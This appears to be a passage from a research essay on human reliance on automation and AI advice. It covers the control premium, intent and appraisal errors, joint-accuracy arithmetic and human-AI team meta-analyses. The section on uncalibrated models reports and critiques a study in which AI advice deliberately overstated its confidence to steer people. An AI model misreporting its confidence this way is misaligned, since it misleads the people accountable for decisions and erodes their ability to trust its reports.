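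The experiment partly supports the fourth premise, since feedback cut disuse by about a third. But if a designer had used only feedback, more than half of the disuse would have remained.

### What people give up to keep control

The earlier experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues give some idea of why people do this. Students saw about 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and had to say whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Afterwards they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen trials, and had to choose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the aid's. If a student was wrong on 20 per cent of slides and the aid on 10 per cent, she could expect $4.00 from her own decisions and $4.50 from the aid's, so keeping control would cost her 50 cents.

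The students also explained their choices in writing. Some felt morally obliged to rely on themselves, and one wrote that being paid for their own performance "seems more 'fair' to me". Only 17 per cent of students with an automated aid gave such a reason, compared with 44 per cent of those whose aid was another person. Among students whose aid had made about as many errors as they had, 71 per cent wrote, correctly, that relying on it would not earn them more, so their choice was not an error.

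Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that self-reliance gives people an illusion of control. An operator under that illusion falsely believes that she improves the odds by choosing for herself, which is an appraisal error. She would be making an intent error if she knew that she didn't improve them and wanted to choose anyway.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) separated people's beliefs about ability from their wish for control. Participants estimated how likely they and a partner were to answer particular quiz questions correctly, then bet on one or the other. If they had wanted only to maximise their earnings, their estimates would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time. They did so 64.9 per cent of the time, and on average would give up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings to keep control. This premium varied widely between people. In an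 earlier version of the paper (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), the most common premium was zero, more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some preferred to depend on their partner.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) replaced the partner with an algorithm in *The intrinsic value of choice*. Fifty people first made 120 choices between pairs of shapes, trying to work out which shapes would win them £10 or save them from losing it. There was no pattern to find, so everyone was right half the time. Then, for each new pair, they could choose themselves or delegate to an algorithm whose success rate and fee they could see.

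Delegating was the better choice on half of the trials, but people did it on only 29 per cent. When they stood to win money, they chose for themselves on 47 per cent of the trials where they should have delegated, and delegated on only 5 per cent of those where they should have chosen for themselves. Overconfidence explains a little of this reluctance to delegate, since people thought they were right 57 per cent of the time. When the better option was judged by each person's own estimate of their accuracy, the two error rates were 44 and 9 per cent.

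On average, people were as likely to delegate as not when the algorithm's expected payoff was £2.50 higher than what they expected from their own choice. With a £10 prize, that is like requiring an advantage of 25 percentage points. A machine that makes 10 errors in 100 when the operator makes 20 has an advantage of only 10 points, so an operator with a *c* of this size would reject it.

People's estimates of how often they delegated correctly were about right on average, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues infer that these people knew they were losing money. The evidence doesn't establish this, because someone can know that about a quarter of her choices are wrong without knowing which ones. The fees also make the result harder to interpret, since a person who dislikes paying for advice, or who miscalculates what it is worth after the fee, would also delegate too seldom.

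### Competing with the machine

In American folklore, John Henry was a railway worker who raced a steam drill, beat it and died from the effort. In 2009 Beck, McKinney, Dzindolet and Pierce used the name *John Henry effect* for cases where people are unwilling to use automation because they are competing with it. They expected the effect to be stronger when people were more personally invested in the work done without the machine.

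In a target detection experiment, operators learned how many errors had occurred with and without the machine. Some then chose between their own performance and the machine's, and others between another person's and the machine's. Those who could rely on themselves were more likely to reject a better machine and less likely to accept a worse one. This tendency to compete with the machine is therefore harmful only when the machine is better.

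Competition could explain this pattern, but so could ordinary overconfidence. An operator may think her error count understates her ability, perhaps because she was still learning the task, without thinking the same of a stranger's count. Competition would be a more convincing explanation if the effect grew when researchers presented the machine as a rival and shrank when they presented it as a tool.

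Intent errors may not be hasty, so asking operators to slow down might not prevent them. Cornelius (2015) studied these errors in a graduate thesis, *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, using the distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Participants made simulated combat decisions about whether to fire, and some could take advice from a machine that never erred. Access to the machine reduced errors. People with the machine were faster than people without it when they chose correctly whether to rely on it, but slower when they chose wrongly.

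Wrong choices were thus not especially hasty, and telling operators to slow down looks like poor advice. But examining the scene oneself may simply take longer than accepting the machine's answer, so the delay doesn't prove that people were deliberating about whether to accept it.

Cornelius also varied the reward for correct decisions between 0, 3 and 6 credit points, which made no significant difference. Theory does not clearly predict the effect of higher stakes. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that high stakes make people put more effort into the task and so rely less on automation, and they mention soldiers in the Gulf War who turned their automated systems off. Yet they also predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in their own experiments. Credit points are too weak an incentive to show what happens when lives are at risk.

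### Motives that an accuracy score leaves out

Calling a choice an intent error assumes that the operator should care only about the measured outcome. Owens and colleagues point out that money people lose through mistaken beliefs is easy to count as harm, but money they give up for control may not be. Similarly, accepting a few more errors in exchange for something else the operator values may not be harmful if she knows how many to expect and is the one who suffers from them, but at work the errors often affect other people.

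*Responsibility* for errors can lead an operator to choose the less accurate option because it brings her less blame. Suppose a radiologist makes 20 errors in every 100 cases alone and 10 if she follows a program, but her hospital blames her three times as severely for an error she makes by following it. If each error she makes alone brings one unit of blame, she receives 20 units working alone and 30 with the program. Ignoring the program is a sensible way to protect her career, but it doubles the errors her patients suffer. The remedy is to change how the hospital assigns blame, because she already knows the program is more accurate. Responsibility can also have the opposite effect. Dzindolet and colleagues expect people who share a task with a good machine to feel less necessary and make less effort, as people sometimes do in groups.

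The *effort of engaging the system* tends to keep operators with whichever option they started with, so it can cause misuse or disuse. Avoiding that effort is legitimate when the setup would take longer than the job, although it will count as disuse if the score is based only on errors. Avoiding it is a mistake when a few minutes of setup would prevent an accident, and the designer could then help most by shortening the setup.

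*Workload* raises a similar problem. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which people relied too much on automated monitoring when they also had two tasks to do by hand, but not when monitoring was their only task. A score for monitoring alone counts the failures they missed and leaves out what they achieved on the other tasks. Whether they made an error depends on which task mattered most. (People don't always respond to workload this way: Patton's students found the harder version of their task more demanding but used the alert no more often.)

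There is little direct evidence about professional identity, but research on authorship is closely related. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a 2016 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people were willing to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did only if they could slightly affect the result. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a cooking game with AI partners and judged a partner more predictable and more effective when they could adjust its behaviour. Designers could therefore give operators a small say in the result, which might reduce accuracy less than if operators refused to use the automation at all.

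When an operator works by hand to keep her skills, her employer should share that goal, because she may need those skills when the automation fails. This supports letting her practise by hand on tasks where an extra error does little harm.

*Enjoyment* is sometimes a reasonable motive for choosing the worse option, though it is the easiest to dismiss. A ship's officer who likes steering can take the helm in calm, open water with almost no harm to anyone. If he does so in a narrow channel where the autopilot steers better, he puts his passengers at risk. Conversely, Dzindolet and colleagues predict that people may hand boring tasks to a machine even when it does them badly.

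### Did the operators believe the feedback?

Some apparent intent errors may be appraisal errors. An operator who learns that she made 40 errors and the machine 20 may still expect to do better than the machine on the next trial. She may think she has improved since the early trials, that the machine was lucky, or that she has a clear view of this target. Nearly a quarter of the students in one of the earlier experiments explained their disuse of the aid by writing that they trusted it less than themselves.

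Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, provide evidence that people absorb only part of what they see. In their experiment, 240 people used a simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Their estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, prescribes. They also carried their opinions from one task to the next: an estimate that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting estimate 3 or 4 points higher in the next. Their decisions to rely on the system depended mainly on these estimates. (The paper is inconsistent about self-confidence. The abstract reports that it reduced reliance among people with the same beliefs about the AI, and the introduction that it did not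 predict reliance once the researchers took those beliefs into account.)

Learning half as much as one should could easily produce what looks like an intent error. Imagine an operator who is right 80 per cent of the time and a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, when she believes the reverse. If feedback moves each belief a little less than halfway to the truth, she will still think that she is slightly better and will work by hand. A researcher who assumed that she had accepted the figures would record an intent error. (Biswas and colleagues studied learning from individual results, and people may find a total easier to accept.)

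*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2020) raises a similar doubt about research on control. It concludes that choice rarely produces such an illusion in well-controlled experiments, and that when it seems to, some participants already believed that supposedly identical options differed. The same objection applies to the experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues. People saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate, so they could have felt sure about some pairs, but they estimated their accuracy only once, at the end.

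The objection probably accounts for some of the 55 per cent disuse that remained after feedback in the 2007 experiment. The success of scenario training is also ambiguous, because the training may have corrected operators' appraisals by teaching them that past errors predict future ones. But the objection can't easily explain the bets in the experiment by Owens and colleagues, who compared people's choices with probabilities those people had stated themselves. Intent errors therefore seem to be real, though less common than the disuse remaining after feedback would suggest.

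A better experiment would measure beliefs between the feedback and the choice. After learning both error counts, operators would estimate how many of the next ten trials they and the machine would get right, and would earn money for accurate estimates. They would then commit to one option for all ten trials before seeing any of them, so that a clear view of one target could not affect the choice. Operators who relied on themselves because they expected to do better than the machine would be making an appraisal error. Those who relied on themselves despite expecting the machine to do better might be making an intent error.

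To rule out mistakes in reasoning, the researchers could also offer each operator two lotteries whose chances of winning match her estimates for herself and the machine. If she takes the lottery with the better odds but still prefers her own work to the machine's, she understands the odds and wants something besides winning. Some participants should choose before they give any estimates, because asking for estimates may change the choice. In the 2012 version of their paper, Owens and colleagues found that people bet on themselves more often when they saw the quiz questions and never had to state a probability.

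## Whether accurate beliefs improve joint performance

An operator can have accurate beliefs, act on them and still gain little. How much she gains depends on how finely her beliefs separate one case from another. Suppose a radiologist reads chest scans and hand scans in equal numbers, and has a program that can read either. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Radiologist right | Program right | Better of the two |
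|---|---|---|---|
| Chest scans | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Hand scans | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Average | 75% | 80% | 90% |

If she wrongly thinks she averages 85 per cent, she will read every scan herself and score 75. If she learns both true averages, she will use the program for everything and score 80. If she learns all four figures, she will read the chest scans herself, leave the hand scans to the program and score 90. Correcting her beliefs about the averages adds 5 points, and resolution adds another 10.

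She could score 90 even with poorly calibrated beliefs. Suppose she knows her own accuracy but thinks the program reads only 50 per cent of chest scans and 70 per cent of hand scans correctly. Both estimates are 20 points too low, but she still picks the better option every time.

Chest scans and hand scans are easy to tell apart, but many kinds of case are not. When she mistakes one kind for the other, she uses the weaker option, which is right 65 per cent of the time on average. If she recognises a share *q* of cases correctly, her score is

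*90q + 65(1 − q)*

This exceeds 80 only if *q* is above 60 per cent. If she is worse than that at recognising the cases, she should use the program for everything.

In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for each answer scored about the same as the AI alone, which scored 60 per cent. The researchers then applied a rule to those people's responses that took the AI's answer when its most probable answer was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the person's. This would have raised the score to 69.5 per cent. The rule accepted 95 per cent of the AI's correct answers, while the people had accepted 76 per cent, but it corrected 31 per cent of the AI's errors, while the people had corrected 38 per cent. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, and it chose between the two answers for people, so the result doesn't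 show that people could learn to make that choice themselves.

Sorting cases between people and an AI also helps less if people see the AI's answers to the questions left for them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 of them. Showing people its output made them much more accurate on those 46 but hardly helped on the other 76, where they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

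### Why more reliance and better decisions are different things

A designer who sees people follow an AI system more often may assume that they are making better decisions. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, explain why this doesn't follow. They consider yes-or-no decisions in which a person sees a recommendation and either follows or overrides it. The decision is correct if she follows good advice or overrides bad advice. In their terms, final accuracy works out as

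*AI's accuracy + overrides that fix an error − overrides that spoil a correct answer*

The person therefore improves on the AI only if she fixes more answers than she spoils.

Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right 70 times in 100 and a person who can't tell its good advice from its bad. She follows half of its recommendations and gets 50 decisions right. With one kind of explanation, she follows 30 recommendations, all of them correct. Overriding the other 70 fixes all 30 of the AI's errors but also changes 40 correct answers to wrong ones, so she gets 60 decisions right. With another kind, she follows 90 recommendations and overrides 10 correct ones, and again gets 60 right. Both explanations improve her decisions by the same amount, although one reduces her reliance and the other increases it.

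Someone who follows 70 of the 100 recommendations could score anything from 40 to 100, depending on which ones she follows. If she can't tell good advice from bad, her expected score is 58.

People who rely too little on an AI can lose any chance of outperforming it. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a person who follows less than 80 per cent of its advice can't beat it, however skilled she is. She overrides more than 20 recommendations in every 100 when only 10 are wrong, so she must introduce more errors than she corrects.

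Schoeffer and colleagues apply their method to a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which an AI was right about 67 per cent of the time. People shown one type of explanation overrode about 14 of every 100 recommendations. About 4 of these overrides corrected an error and 10 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, so people scored 61.5 per cent. Schoeffer and colleagues call this over-reliance, because people followed 86 per cent of the advice when only 67 per cent of it was correct. But they would have scored about 67 per cent by following all of it. Telling them to rely on the AI less would have helped only if they had also become better at spotting its errors.

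Luck can hide this problem in small studies. If an AI gets seven out of ten decisions right and a person follows seven of its recommendations, chosen at random, she has an 18 per cent chance of getting more right than the AI does.

### People with AI compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. To compare different tasks, the paper used *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a *g* of 0.5 a medium-sized effect.

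People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The second result depended heavily on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. An AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 55 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent and people scored 81 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. By the formula above, people spoiled 4 more of the AI's answers than they fixed in every 100 hotel reviews, but fixed 17 more than they spoiled in every 100 pictures of birds. Vaccaro and colleagues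 suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

Displaying the AI's confidence or explaining its answers made no significant difference across the experiments. This is discouraging for designers who hope to improve results with such displays, although a few displays may help even if there is no significant effect on average.

Results with newer, stronger models are mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in the subset of experiments from 2022 and 2023, compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, find a loss again in newer studies, all with generative AI.

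| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2026 analysis covers 420 papers, but its comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone uses only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone. Excluding eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, many of the AI models tested are probably well behind those people use now.

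Results from medical studies are similarly mixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that people working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which a language model diagnosed cases better than physicians, but physicians who could use it were no more accurate than those using conventional methods. The same paper mentions a study by McDuff and colleagues in which a model did improve physicians' diagnoses.

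These comparisons show that people's reliance on AI could be improved, as the fifth premise requires. They don't show that more accurate beliefs would improve it, because they compare scores without measuring what people believed. When the AI performs better than people do alone, people who knew this and followed all its advice would match its score. To beat the AI, they would also need to know where they are better.

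A designer can sometimes use that knowledge for them by assigning some parts of a task to the person and others to the AI. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work performed better, relative to the person or AI alone (whichever was stronger), than combinations that didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison is exploratory and that other differences between the experiments could explain the result.

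### When overstated confidence improves decisions

The strongest counterexample to the case for accurate beliefs is a study in which people made better decisions when they were misled. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to judge a painting's period, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic and how much a stranger earned. People marked which of two answers they chose and how sure they were on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale and could then move their mark. The "AI" advice was actually the average response of an earlier group of people, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

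People changed their answers only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to model how people respond to advice, then searched for the change to the AI's stated confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate. The change they found made the advice sound more certain than it should have, but never altered which answer the AI recommended.

New participants saw either the original advice or a more confident version. The more confident version improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, who had not contributed to the model of behaviour, the overstated advice raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The gains were larger on these two tasks, where the advice was right about 90 per cent of the time, than on the other two, where it was right 78 per cent of the time.

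People can benefit from overstated confidence when they give advice too little weight. Suppose a woman is 70 per cent sure that a painting is Baroque, and the AI is 80 per cent sure that it is Renaissance. If both figures are calibrated and the two judgements rest on independent evidence, the chance that it is Renaissance is 63 per cent, so she should change her answer. But suppose she gives her own view twice the weight of the AI's. Her estimate for Renaissance is then

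*(2 × 30 + 80) ÷ 3 = 47 per cent*

She keeps the wrong answer more often than she should. If the AI instead reports 95 per cent confidence, her estimate rises to 52 per cent and she switches. The AI's overstated confidence makes up for her giving its advice too little weight, just as two errors could cancel in the comparison rule.

The same exaggeration would harm someone who weighs advice correctly. If they are 90 per cent sure that the painting is Baroque and the AI reports its true confidence of 80 per cent that it is not, they should end up 69 per cent sure that it is Baroque and keep their answer. If the AI claimed 95 per cent instead, they would switch to the answer that is less likely to be right.

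This result counts against the idea that people need calibrated beliefs to make better decisions, but not against the fifth premise, because people relied on good advice more and their results improved. They probably improved because they followed the advice more often, since the change gave them no new information about which recommendations were wrong.

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the AI in their experiments can mislead people and say their methods are not ready for practical use. The deception is especially hard to defend when an operator is accountable for the decision. Operators may also use the AI's confidence for more than choosing between two answers. For example, a doctor might order a second test whenever a program displays less than 90 per cent confidence in a diagnosis. If it displays 95 per cent when it should display 80, she will skip tests that her patients need.

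Nizri and colleagues adjusted for how people perceive probabilities, which suggests a possible defence of exaggerated figures, since they may give people the right impression. But perceptions of probability vary from person to person, and anyone who takes an exaggerated figure at face value will be misled.

The adjustment may also fail on other tasks. The researchers fitted it to Americans and it then worked for British participants, but the British participants did two of the same tasks. Vodrahalli and colleagues also didn't test experts, and the AI advice in their study was generally more accurate than the people who received it. If an operator is more accurate than the AI, making her follow it more often could easily lower her accuracy.

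It is also unclear whether the benefit would last. Participants never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't discover the exaggeration, but operators at work might. If an AI reports 95 per cent confidence on 20 cases and is right 80 per cent of the time, it will make about four errors. A system that was 95 per cent reliable would make four or more less than 2 per cent of the time. An operator who noticed would have good reason to discount the AI's confidence from then on, even when it was accurate. The designer would then have to exaggerate even more to get the same effect.

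### Is calibrated trust the wrong aim?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied trust calibration to problems it doesn't fit. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The tool is right about the distance, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker gets caught in the storm, slips and injures her head. We learn little about whether she made a good decision from knowing that the tool was trustworthy about distance.

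Benk and Sokol distinguish *small-world* problems, where the options and their possible consequences are known, from *large-world* problems, where some are unknown or unknowable. Trust calibration needs a correct answer to compare the AI's output with, and it assumes that the person's goals and options stay fixed. In large-world problems there may be no such answer, and talking to the AI may change what the person wants.

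Benk and Sokol add that following advice is only one way to deal with uncertainty. The hiker could also wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced. They therefore want AI systems to help people work out their goals, options and strategy as well as recommend a choice.

One reply, which Benk and Sokol attribute to Guo and colleagues (2024), is to define good reliance more precisely by comparing people's decisions with the best ones possible given the information they had. Benk and Sokol object that this works only if someone has first decided what the options are and how much each outcome matters.

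A better reply is that the hiker took a reliable answer about distance as advice about the storm. If she had known that the tool compared distances and ignored shelter, she could have trusted it about distance and decided for herself whether to risk the storm. Many large decisions contain smaller questions whose answers can be checked. Nobody can score a patient's choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one, but researchers can check how accurately a program predicts survival under each treatment. The patient needs to know how far to trust those predictions, even though they can't settle the choice.

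The reply has limits. When an AI system changes a person's goals, or when none of its advice can be checked, there may be no agreed measure of joint performance with which to test the fifth premise. Benk and Sokol accept that trust calibration is useful for well-defined problems, so their argument only narrows the range of problems it applies to. Their alternative is to judge decisions by how people reached them, but they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

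*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed for systems that adjust people's trust while they work. According to the paper, some of the apparent gap between trust and trustworthiness may come from how researchers measure them, even on well-defined tasks.

### When the automation is nearly always better

Suppose an AI system is right 97 per cent of the time, an operator is right 60 per cent of the time, and she knows of no kind of case on which she does better. She then gains nothing by distinguishing between kinds of case. She only needs accurate beliefs about how often she and the system are right on average to decide to follow its advice.

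She could still improve on it by catching its errors, but this becomes harder as the system gets better. On yes-or-no questions, an operator who catches half the errors of a system that is right 80 per cent of the time will improve the results if she overrides fewer than 12.5 per cent of its correct answers. If the system is right 97 per cent of the time, that limit falls to about 1.5 per cent, and the sensitivity (*d′*) she needs rises from about 1.2 to 2.2.

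Rare errors are also harder to notice. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that because human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, checking AI output can cost more as the AI becomes more accurate. It cites Bastani and Cachon, who conclude that employers would have to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as accuracy improves.

People may also think they have checked the output well when they haven't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct results, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes introduced hidden defects. They were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks that could not reveal the problem, and some saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it.

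Showing an agent's work doesn't necessarily solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed small but important errors when they read a detailed record of the agent's steps. Displays focused on the steps gave people useful context, but could also give them reasons to accept a result they should have questioned. Citations can mislead people just as polished writing can, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

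*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that when an AI is more accurate than human experts, a person should treat its output as one reason among others and not simply let it replace their own judgement. This keeps people engaged, which may help them preserve their expertise, and it leaves room for justified mistrust. But the operator's own reasons will improve the decision only if they include something the AI has missed and she weighs them correctly. If she is right 60 per cent of the time and the AI is right 97 per cent of the time, her disagreement alone should almost never change the answer.

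An operator who can't recognise the system's errors has to depend on tests by people who know the right answers or have the time and expertise to work them out. For some tasks, there may be no such people.

A radiologist who can't find the errors in a much better program's readings may still be able to recognise when conditions differ from those in the program's tests. She might notice that her hospital has installed a new type of scanner, and ask whether anyone has tested the program on its images. Similarly, the officers on the *Royal Majesty* needed to know only whether the GPS receiver still had its satellite signals, and didn't have to judge each position it gave.
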